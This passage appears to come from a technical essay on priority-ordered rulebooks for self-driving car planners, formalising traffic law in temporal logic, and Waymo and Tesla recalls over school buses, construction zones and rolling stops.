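Suppose the rulebook ranks blockage first and path length last, but doesn't rank lane keeping and clearance against each other. Waiting then ranks below every other option. Crossing the line ranks above swinging wide, because the two differ only in path length. But neither squeezing past nor crossing the line ranks above the other, because squeezing past is worse on clearance, crossing the line is worse on lane keeping, and they tie on blockage, the only higher-ranked rule.

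Censi and colleagues ran a planner with lane keeping ranked above clearance, and then with the order reversed. The car squeezed past an obstacle within its lane when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the lane line when clearance did.

Because blockage is at the top of the list, waiting comes last even if the van is about to leave. A real rulebook would put a rule against collisions above blockage, which would stop the car from pulling out in front of an oncoming lorry. But a car that ranked clearance above lane keeping would then squeeze past the van with 20 centimetres to spare instead of waiting ten seconds for the lorry to pass, because blockage still outranks clearance.

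### Filling in the missing priorities

Censi and colleagues leave relations open on purpose. A regulator can fix a few important priorities, and each developer can settle the rest. They allow three operations for this:

- Priority refinement adds a priority between two rules that had none, as with lane keeping and clearance.
- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one number that rises whenever either violation rises, such as a weighted sum.
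- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each operation provably preserves every strict preference already in the rulebook, so if the regulator's version ranks one trajectory above another, the developer's version does too.

Adding a rule anywhere but at the bottom can reverse earlier rankings. If path length is the only rule, squeezing past ranks above crossing the line, but adding a clearance rule above path length reverses that order. The guarantee therefore does not hold when a country adds a new safety rule near the top.

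Aggregating rules also brings weights back. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues merged a penalty for changing lanes close to a junction with a penalty for turning sharply, and the car's path depended on how heavily they weighted sharp turns. Large rulebooks probably need a lot of merging. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

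### Preferring a collision that someone else caused

Priorities can also take account of blame. Suppose a vehicle is coming towards the car in its own lane, the car cannot stop in time, and swerving would make it hit another vehicle in the opposite lane. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two, and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that someone else caused. The car then stays in its lane and hits the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. They regard this as the idea behind RSS, the safe-distance model.

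A test of this used a planner whose estimate of the scene suddenly included two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. When one rule scored both collisions by the car's speed at impact, the car swerved, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. When fault ranked first, the car stayed in its lane, where the impact was faster. On these figures, a car that brakes over the 12-metre gap hits the other vehicle at about 4.1 metres per second. If swerving added two metres to the gap, the impact speed would fall to 2.5 metres per second.

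The objection is that the car accepts a harder crash to avoid blame, although blame matters much less than injury to the people inside. A strict order sets no limit on this, so the car would accept a fatal crash that someone else caused to avoid denting a bumper through its own fault. In the ranking's defense, swerving would shift the harm from the driver who created the danger to the driver in the opposite lane, who has done nothing wrong.

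Ranking harm to people above fault would prevent the extreme cases. But two collisions almost never transfer exactly the same energy to the people involved, so harm alone would decide nearly every case.

### What strict priority gives up

The same problem affects any finely measured rule near the top of a strict order. Trajectories rarely tie on such a rule, so even a tiny difference outweighs all the rules below it. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example in which strict priority selects an option that violates the higher rule by 1 and the lower rule by a million over one that violates the higher rule by 1.001 and the lower rule by 1.

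Uncertainty makes this worse, because nearly every manoeuvre carries some small risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. The car has four options.

| | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed at impact (m/s) | Other rules broken |
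|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | About 13 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going, one metre out of lane | 0 | | Lane keeping |

The rulebook puts avoiding pedestrians first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, neither of which outranks the other. In the example, slowing gently is ten times as likely to end in a collision as driving on, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is giving way. If the car ranks its options by average collision severity with no tolerance, it brakes to a stop, and it would do the same for every such group of people on a pavement.

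Strict priority also rules out creeping past the van, the compromise that no choice of weights could produce. The car squeezes past if speed ranks first and waits if clearance does.

### How tolerances bring the trade-offs back

One remedy is to ignore small differences on the higher rule, but this can make preferences circular. Suppose clearance outranks time, and the car ignores differences in clearance of up to 10 centimetres. Trajectory A has a clearance of 100 centimetres and takes 30 seconds, B has 92 and takes 20, and C has 84 and takes 10. B beats A because their clearances count as equal and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it has 16 centimetres more clearance, which is over the 10-centimetre limit.

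Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues found a related fault when they considered this kind of tolerance for their search algorithm. One option could be nearly as good as a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being nearly as good as the third. The algorithm can't discard options safely when this happens, so they chose another definition. That definition avoids the fault but treats the two options in their example as equally good, although one is a million times worse on the lower-priority rule.

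Wongpiromsarn instead compares each option with a fixed limit. A rule counts only the risk above its limit:

counted violation = the larger of (risk − limit) and 0

All options within the limit tie, and the next rule ranks them. Wongpiromsarn proves that this never produces circular preferences. With a limit of 90 centimetres in the clearance example, A and B comply and C does not, so B ranks first. A suitable limit on clearance also makes creeping past the van the best option, since it is quicker than waiting and leaves enough room.

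The limits then determine what the car does about the pedestrians.

| What the designer tolerates | What the car does |
|---|---|
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision | Keeps going |
| Only a smaller chance, and no departure from the lane | Brakes to a stop |
| Only a smaller chance, but up to a metre out of lane | Keeps going, one metre out of lane |
| A collision at up to 14 m/s, however likely, and no departure from the lane | Slows down gently |

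The last row shows that the measure of risk matters as much as the limit. The measure used there depends only on how bad the worst possible collision would be, not on how likely it is, so it leads to the manoeuvre most likely to hit someone.

Whoever sets these limits decides how much risk pedestrians should bear to keep traffic moving, the trade-off that ranking the goals seemed to avoid. In a weighted sum, the acceptable risk rises with the time saved, while a limit allows the same risk to save a second as to save an hour. A limit on each manoeuvre doesn't cap the total risk, because small risks add up across a fleet, as in the crosswalk example. When every option exceeds the limit, strict priority applies again, and tiny differences in risk determine the choice.

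In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), Wongpiromsarn turns this into a search procedure that applies the rules in order of priority. For each rule, the software keeps only the options that meet the limit or, if none do, those that exceed it by the least. If the rulebook is partial, its missing priorities must be filled in first. The added priorities never contradict the original rulebook, but they settle choices it left open, such as whether to squeeze past the van or cross the line.

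### Imitating priorities with very large weights

Optimising one priority level after another takes time, and a planner may have to decide ten times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster planner, built mostly at Torc Robotics. The planner sorts the rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and adds up penalties whose weights differ by orders of magnitude from tier to tier. It typically took 28 milliseconds to find a plan, and at most 104.

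They say this only biases the planner towards the higher tiers, and a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a loss in a higher one. Violations are also squared, which makes the penalties for small ones very low. If safety had a weight of a million and comfort a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.01 would carry a penalty of 100, the same as a comfort violation of 10. The rules in a tier also share one penalty at each moment, set by the worst violation, so a car that is already breaking one rule can break another in the same tier to the same degree without increasing the penalty.

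In 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner complied with safety and traffic rules almost exactly as often on average as the human drivers in the recordings. But its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower for speed limits and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface. The planner records how far it broke each rule, so an engineer can see afterwards which goal it compromised.

Weights can reproduce a strict priority order exactly if each goal is marked only as broken or not broken. Chang and colleagues give each goal a weight of 2 to the power of the number of goals below it. Four goals in strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking all of the lower three adds 7 to the penalty, still less than the 8 for breaking the top one. But the score then doesn't reflect how bad each violation was.

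### How well rulebooks match people's judgements

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, mainly at the self-driving company Motional, tested a rulebook against human opinion. They created 92 simulated traffic scenes with several ways of driving through each. Sixty-five people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos of the same scene and chose the more reasonable drive in each pair. They made 40,560 choices covering 1,682 pairs.

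Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. Helou and colleagues compared it with models trained on people's choices using the same 14 violation scores. The rulebook could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because it did not specify whether clearance on the left or on the right mattered more. A small decision tree, which applies a short series of tests to the scores, ranked those pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each model matched the crowd's overall preference.

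| | All pairs | Pairs where at most 60% of people agreed | Pairs where more than 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with small decision tree | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4 | 56.5 | 86.4 |
| Logistic regression, a learned weighted sum | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Random forest, many decision trees voting | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |

Participants also disagreed with each other. The median participant matched the crowd's overall preference 84.1 per cent of the time, so no model could be expected to score much higher on the closely split pairs. More than 90 per cent of participants agreed on only 45 per cent of the pairs. The rulebook's preference differed from the majority's on about one in eight of these pairs, and these errors are more informative than those on closely split pairs.

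The averages give every pair equal weight, which hides the main advantage of strict priority. One pair compared hitting a pedestrian with hitting a vehicle. The weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 people ranked hitting the vehicle as better. Putting pedestrian collisions at the top of a rulebook prevents this mistake, which a model trained on ordinary preferences can make.

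In another pair of drives, similar to the van example, one car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right and the other went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gave higher priority to staying on the correct side, so the close pass ranked better, but all 14 people who judged the pair chose the other drive. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule below a threshold learned from data, a tolerance like those above.

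The study used only sunny scenes without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users did not react to the car. Speed and comfort were also hard to judge from the videos, which did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

### Grouping the goals in ScenicRules

Choosing priorities one pair at a time becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. Chang and colleagues calculate that the 19 goals in their ScenicRules benchmark allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sort the goals into seven groups and rank the groups. By default, goals that directly affect safety come first, followed by keeping to the road, making traffic safer and smoother, predictability, precautions, and lastly progress and passenger comfort.

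This rulebook's agreement with people on the Reasonable Crowd pairs was 80.9 per cent, the figure given earlier as about 81. Adjusting thresholds, such as the required clearance, raised it to 81.8 per cent. But Chang and colleagues left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, so the test doesn't show how much progress people would give up for a small gain in safety, the trade-off where strict priority is most doubtful.

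Choosing a separate order for each scene, with the safety group always on top, raised agreement to about 86 per cent. The orders were fitted to the same judgements used to measure agreement, so the figure probably overstates how well they would work in new scenes. Changing the order does make sense in one scene, where pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to restore clearance, but most people wanted the car to carry on predictably because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves.

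Chang and colleagues also used the benchmark to test two simulated drivers, a hand-written planner that followed a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They used 200 ordinary scenes and 27 based on Californian collision reports, with software that varied the details of each scene to look for failures. Between 77 and 99 per cent of runs broke at least one rule, depending on the driver and the type of scene. The learned policy broke every rule at some point, and the hand-written planner broke all but one.

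These percentages are a poor guide to how either would drive on an ordinary day, because the software was searching for situations that cause failures, and drifting out of lane counted as a failure. The combinations of broken rules are more informative. In one scene, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the car's path at a junction. The car hit it in one run and avoided it in another by swerving off the drivable area. Each run broke three rules, so a count of broken rules would treat them as equal, but the rulebook ranks the swerve as less serious.

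### Relaxing rules that conflict

*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require a fixed ranking of the rules that can be relaxed. Wu and Lyu write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "always stay two metres from the cyclist". Each rule has a score that is negative when the car breaks it. A planner that treats every rule as a hard limit finds no solution when the rules conflict, and may stop in the road. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances as an example of the danger.

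The designer divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. The software gives each negotiable rule an allowance for how far the car may break it, and finds the smallest total allowance that leaves the car at least one possible movement. For each movement that uses this total or slightly more, it estimates the risk to every other road user by multiplying the chance of a collision by its severity and the person's vulnerability. It discards a movement if another is at least as safe for all of those road users.

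One of their two simulations shows why the second step matters. A car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The rules forbid entering the emergency lane and require a safe distance from the vehicle behind and from a cyclist in the opposite lane. With the smallest total allowance, which keeps rule violations to a minimum, the car moves only slightly into the emergency lane and remains exposed. With the second step, it accelerates further into the emergency lane and out of the way.

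The method still contains weights, because adding up the allowances treats a metre too close to the cyclist as equal to a metre into the emergency lane. Dividing the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable also creates a priority order with two levels. In both simulations the only non-negotiable rule was to stay on the drivable area, so keeping a safe distance from a pedestrian was negotiable. Several movements can remain after the second step, each better for one person and worse for another. The software then picks the one closest to what its ordinary controller would have done, which has no particular connection with who would be hurt.

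## Writing traffic law and its exceptions into software

Traffic law is an obvious source of rules for a rulebook, but lawmakers write it for human drivers, who can usually tell what "sufficient distance" requires. A planner needs each rule stated precisely enough to determine whether a trajectory complies with it.

### From a statute to a formula

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated part of the German traffic code, covering dual carriageways such as motorways, into machine-interpretable form. One rule requires drivers to keep far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely "even if it suddenly slows down or stops".

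They first split a rule into a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must then do. Here the premise is that the car is following another vehicle, and the conclusion is that the gap is large enough. They then look for exceptions and add to the premise that none applies. Finally, they replace each phrase with a label, such as "following" or "safe-gap", that software can mark true or false at any moment.

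Linear temporal logic combines the labels into formulas. It is a simpler relative of the signal temporal logic in the previous section, and a trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it, with no score for how severe the violation is.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬a | a is false |
| a ∧ b | a and b are both true |
| a ∨ b | At least one of a and b is true |
| a ⇒ b | If a is true, b is true |
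| G a | a is true now and at every later moment |
| X a | a is true at the next moment |
| a U b | a stays true until b becomes true |

The rule on following distance becomes

G(following ⇒ safe-gap)

The software still has to work out whether "safe-gap" is true. It compares the actual gap with a minimum calculated with a braking formula much like the one in RSS.

Even this short formula is stricter than the law. The code requires a sufficient distance "as a rule", which allows for exceptions, but G does not. When another driver cuts in, the car breaks the formula although it has done nothing wrong.

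Other rules depend on the order of events. German drivers may overtake only on the left, and courts have ruled that simply passing a vehicle counts as overtaking. Passing on the right can be written as

passes-right = behind ∧ X(behind U (right U ahead))

A car breaks the rule against passing on the right if it starts behind another vehicle, stays behind until it is to that vehicle's right, and stays to the right until it is ahead. Esterle and colleagues use software to convert the formula for each rule into an automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. Here the automaton moves from "behind" to "right" to "ahead" as the car does, and reaching "ahead" counts as a violation.

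A planner that looks only a few seconds into the future can miss such a violation. Suppose a car starts 10 metres behind another and travels 10 kilometres per hour faster, and both cars are 4.5 metres long. The faster car needs about seven seconds to get completely past. A four-second trajectory, like those in the first section, ends with the faster car still alongside, so it satisfies the formula. By the time a later plan includes the end of the manoeuvre, the car is halfway through it.

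### Numbers the statute does not give

Many labels depend on numbers that are not in the statute. Esterle and colleagues took some of these numbers from court rulings and earlier research, and had to choose the rest themselves.

| Legal requirement | Number in the formula | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a "sufficient distance" | Reaction time of 1 second, plus assumed braking rates | Earlier research and the researchers' own setting |
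| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | At least 10 km/h faster | A court ruling about lorries, which the researchers extended to cars |
| Pass on the right only in dense traffic | At least 8 other vehicles within 20 metres | The researchers |
| Do not speed up while someone overtakes | No acceleration above 0.5 m/s² with a vehicle within 3 metres on the left | The researchers |

The threshold for dense traffic, eight vehicles within 20 metres, has odd effects. A car may not pass on the right until the eighth vehicle comes within range. If cars are 4.5 metres long, the threshold corresponds to gaps of roughly nine metres on a three-lane carriageway but only about four metres on a two-lane one, which is heavy traffic on the first road and close to a standstill on the second.

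Esterle and colleagues checked their formulas against recorded traffic at a German and a Chinese merging site. Drivers followed the vehicle in front too closely about 8 per cent of the time at the German site and 4 per cent at the Chinese one. About a quarter of lane changes at both sites left too little room for the vehicle behind. An earlier check of the distance rule had found far fewer violations, and the researchers attribute the difference to their formula's allowance for reaction time. It is unclear from the recordings whether many drivers break the law or the formula is stricter than the law.

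Software that chooses the most cautious reading of every vague term can still break other rules. California forbids driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is "necessary for safe operation". In 2015 police stopped a Google self-driving car travelling at 24 miles per hour in a 35-mile-per-hour zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 for safety. A formula for this rule might compare the car's speed with the average around it. If the surrounding traffic would otherwise have moved at 35, the Google car's speed would be illegal under a permitted difference of 10 and legal under one of 12. In both cases, the formula leaves out whether the low speed was necessary for safe operation.

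### Adding the exceptions

The ban on passing on the right has several exceptions. It does not apply in lanes that diverge from the main carriageway, in acceleration lanes, in dense traffic, or in built-up areas unless the road is a motorway. With these included, the rule is

G((¬diverging ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)) ⇒ ¬passes-right)

Each exception switches the rule off. The inner bracket contains an exception to the exception for towns, so the rule still applies on a motorway through a town.

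Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, put exceptions in the conclusion instead. They use metric temporal logic, which can also set time limits, such as "within three seconds". Their rule for red lights is

G((at-junction ∧ red) ⇒ (line-ahead ∧ stopped))

The labels again need numerical thresholds. "Stopped" means slower than 0.1 metres per second, so a car could creep forward almost six metres in a minute and still count as stopped. "Line-ahead" means the stop line is no more than a metre away, so a car that waits two metres short of the line breaks the rule.

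German law requires drivers to make way for an ambulance on an emergency call, even if this means crossing the stop line. Manas and Paschke add that exception with an "or":

G((at-junction ∧ red) ⇒ ((line-ahead ∧ stopped) ∨ (emergency-behind ∧ crosses-line)))

They intend this to catch a car that blocks an ambulance, and they built a test scene in which the car stays put and the ambulance hits it. But the formula as written doesn't catch that car, because stopping at the line satisfies the first half of the "or" regardless of what is behind the car. The exception therefore permits the car to make way but doesn't require it to.

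Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, offer a way to express the duty. Their example is a care robot that must open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must refuse, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them after all. They translate "A unless B, in which case C" as two separate requirements:

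(¬B ⇒ A) ∧ (B ⇒ C)

Applied to the red light, with a second exception for pedestrians, this gives three instructions:

- With no emergency vehicle behind, stay behind the line.
- With an emergency vehicle behind and nobody on the crossing, move forward to let it through.
- With an emergency vehicle behind and somebody on the crossing, stay behind the line.

The order of the exceptions matters. If the exception for emergency vehicles overrode the one for pedestrians, the car would drive at the person on the crossing.

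Writing traffic law as formulas can also reveal conflicts within the law. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over vehicles that are joining. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must take turns with merging vehicles. Esterle and colleagues point out that the code does not make the second rule an exception to the first. If a car treats both rules as absolute, there may be no trajectory that satisfies them.

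Writing traffic rules as logical formulas takes expertise in both law and logic. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites a more recent system that uses a language model to translate the rules into metric temporal logic. Even if this makes translation faster, someone would still have to supply the numbers the rules leave out.

The formulas also need accurate labels. Manas and Paschke assumed that the car had correctly recognised each exceptional situation, and they tested only two kinds of exception, partly with scenes they had edited by hand. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which is too slow for a planner that decides several times a second. They suggest running the check only when something like an ambulance or a pedestrian is present, which the car must first detect.

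### Duties outside the list of rules

A car could satisfy every formula in such a collection and still break the law. Dutch law, for example, has detailed rules about lanes, lights and giving way, but it also has a general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic. The ban covers dangerous driving that no detailed rule mentions, and it overrides any detailed rule that would be dangerous to follow. To write that exception as a list of labels, an engineer would have to predict every kind of danger.

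Civil liability adds further duties. When a motor vehicle injures a pedestrian or cyclist in the Netherlands, its owner must pay unless the accident was beyond the driver's control, and courts rarely accept that it was. They expect drivers to anticipate that someone may step out suddenly or cycle at night without lights. If the victim is under 14, the owner almost always pays. The owner of a car that hits someone while passing a bus stop at the speed limit may therefore be liable even if the car broke no traffic rule.

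Dutch law can also excuse a driver who safely runs a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Courts decide such cases on their details, and their rulings are too few and too varied to give software a clear pattern to follow.

The law provides some general ways to resolve conflicts. In the Netherlands, traffic signs take priority over the general rules, traffic lights take priority over signs on who gives way, and an authorised official's instructions take priority over both signs and rules. A rulebook can represent this order easily, but the software must still recognise that someone is an official and work out what the person wants.

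### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained why in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software also had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting for a bus, a car could conclude that it was holding up that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. As formulas, the two rules would look something like this:

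G(bus-signals ⇒ stopped)

G(impeding-priority-vehicle ⇒ move)

These rules conflict when both apply, as the two German merging rules do, and the software resolved the conflict the wrong way. The feature already existed, but the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified cars waiting for school buses as being in the way.

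The change to prediction triggered the failures, but the objective was also wrong. Even with perfect prediction, the car would drive past the school bus if a city bus were stuck behind it, because it would correctly judge that it was impeding a priority vehicle. By the test in the first section, that is a specification error. It had probably gone unnoticed because the two rules seldom conflicted before the August release.

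The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed a remedy that stops the software from ranking the duty not to impede other vehicles above the duty to stay stopped for a school bus. This fix generalises better than a repair to the prediction software alone, because the car should now wait even if its software wrongly classifies it as blocking other vehicles. But the fix covers only school buses, and the filing does not describe how the software ranks the duty not to impede against other duties to wait, such as for a person on a crosswalk.

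Before the recall, NHTSA had opened an investigation after a news report about a Waymo car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. The recall did not end the complaints. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that school officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least five violations after the November update. A complaint quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* described a car that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, so some of these violations may have involved cars that did not have it yet. They may also have had another cause, because a car can pass a bus illegally even if its software never classifies the bus as an obstruction.

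### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall of this kind concerned freeway construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. That points to a fault in perception, since no ranking of rules can help a car that has not detected that a ramp is closed.

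The second group of incidents is harder to classify. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The fault was in the objective if a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something it rated as worse, and in perception if the car did not recognise the zone. The "and/or" does not specify how many of the seven cars had each fault.

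Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The remedy addressed both possible causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority over other freeway hazards. The cars also now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is probably the software change that generalises best, because it helps even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures, but this doesn't help when a road crew closes a lane without notice.

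Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes again. Citing the November recall documents, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. He puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats a press figure of 3,871, which is the number in the earlier filing.

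Eleven incidents in six weeks suggest that the June fix did not cover enough of the ways crews can close a lane. The fix may still have helped, because the number of closures that Waymo cars handled correctly is unknown. The November recall also included Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while the earlier one covered only the fifth. Waymo says that in unusual circumstances a car may inadvertently enter a closed lane and continue along it, but does not make clear whether the car failed to detect the closure or gave something else priority.

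California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide on 18 November and announced the recalls two days later, describing them as standard steps in its approach to safety. At the end of November it was still developing a software fix for closed lanes. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents every failure of this kind, including unforeseen ones, but it also deprives passengers of freeway trips.

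### The traffic break

The California ban also followed an incident in November, when a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, which had no cones or signs. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, usually so that someone can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

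In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed back because drivers clearly weren't meant to overtake a police car that was swerving with its lights on. The officer had in effect imposed a temporary speed limit and a ban on passing through the patrol car's movements alone.

There is no public explanation of how the Waymo software interpreted this situation. It may have classified the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle to pass, which would be an error of perception or prediction. Or it may have recognised a police car but had no rule for one driving this way. Traffic breaks are common on Californian freeways, so the designers knew about them, although the situation may have been unfamiliar to the software. In that respect it resembles the Tempe crash, in which a pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk.

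A rule written for traffic breaks would fix this case and little else. Broader rules could have helped without mentioning traffic breaks, such as never overtaking a police car with its lights on unless directed to, or never using the shoulder to pass slower traffic. Both would need exceptions, for instance when a patrol car is parked at a crash scene and traffic must go around it.

### Intersections directed by hand

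Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers reports that the cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals, and that Waymo had fixed the problem with a software update before filing the recall.

The legal rule here is simple, and a formula for it needs only one exception to the rule about traffic lights:

G((red ∧ ¬official-waves-through) ⇒ stopped)

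A second formula would require the car to stop when an official holds up a hand, even on green. The difficulty is in applying labels such as "official". Hogan asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if the officer sends it towards a freeway it may not use. The first is a problem of perception. In the second, the car must judge a stranger's authority, often from clothing and behaviour. In the third, it may interpret the signal correctly and still have two conflicting instructions, so someone has to decide which takes priority.

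Waymo has not publicly explained which of these problems its update addresses, so it is unclear whether the cars are now better at interpreting hand signals in general or only the kinds that caused trouble. The remedy for construction zones gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. A similar approach could let them interpret a hand signal that no engineer had anticipated, but the car would have to wait in the intersection until someone answered.

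## Where drivers' habits depart from the law

Some traffic rules are clear enough for software to follow exactly, yet careful drivers often break them. Many people roll slowly past a stop sign when nobody is near, keep pace with speeding traffic, or cross a solid line to give a cyclist room. A self-driving car that never does these things may hold up everyone behind it, but allowing them means designing the car to break the law. Self-driving cars can learn such habits from recordings of human driving, and designers have also built them in deliberately.

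### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to a small group of drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, its supervised driver-assistance system. The update let cars roll through some all-way stops, junctions where every road has a stop sign. Tesla later described the feature in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car could roll through only if seven conditions held:

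- The driver had switched the feature on.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The case is unusually clear because Tesla had described the behaviour in detail and it worked as intended, so errors in perception or control cannot explain it. Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about whether the behaviour was a fault.

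Tesla and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, met on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the "rolling stop" feature. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles, and it planned to start disabling the feature through a firmware update in early February. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, although Tesla decided on it a day after the second meeting.

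Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the feature on Twitter. According to Claims Journal, he wrote that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear and nobody was there. The filing gave a higher maximum of 5.6 miles per hour, at which a car has nearly eight times the kinetic energy it has at 2. But even at that speed, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in less than two metres.

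NHTSA replied that federal law bans the sale of vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". A feature can therefore be a defect even if it works as designed. The rolling-stop feature also appeared to break state laws that require a complete stop. The filing states that rolling through "may increase the risk of collision" but does not estimate by how much.

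The lack of known crashes is reassuring, but it does not show that rolling stops were worth the risk, because each one saved so little time. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, stopping fully instead of rolling through at 5.6 miles per hour adds about 1.25 seconds, plus any time at rest. At the prices used earlier for time and for a statistical life, that saving justifies an extra risk of death of about 1 in 1.7 billion. If each of the 53,822 cars had made 1,000 rolling stops, the absence of crashes in about 54 million stops would make a crash risk above roughly 1 in 18 million per stop unlikely. If one such crash in a hundred killed someone, the risk of death could still be about as high as the time saved would justify, before counting any injuries.

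The better argument for a full stop concerns the fourth and fifth conditions. The car rolled through when it detected nobody, but someone could still have been there. A full stop gives the software another second or so to notice a pedestrian it has missed. The pedestrian had not agreed to that risk, unlike the driver, who accepted it by switching the feature on.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

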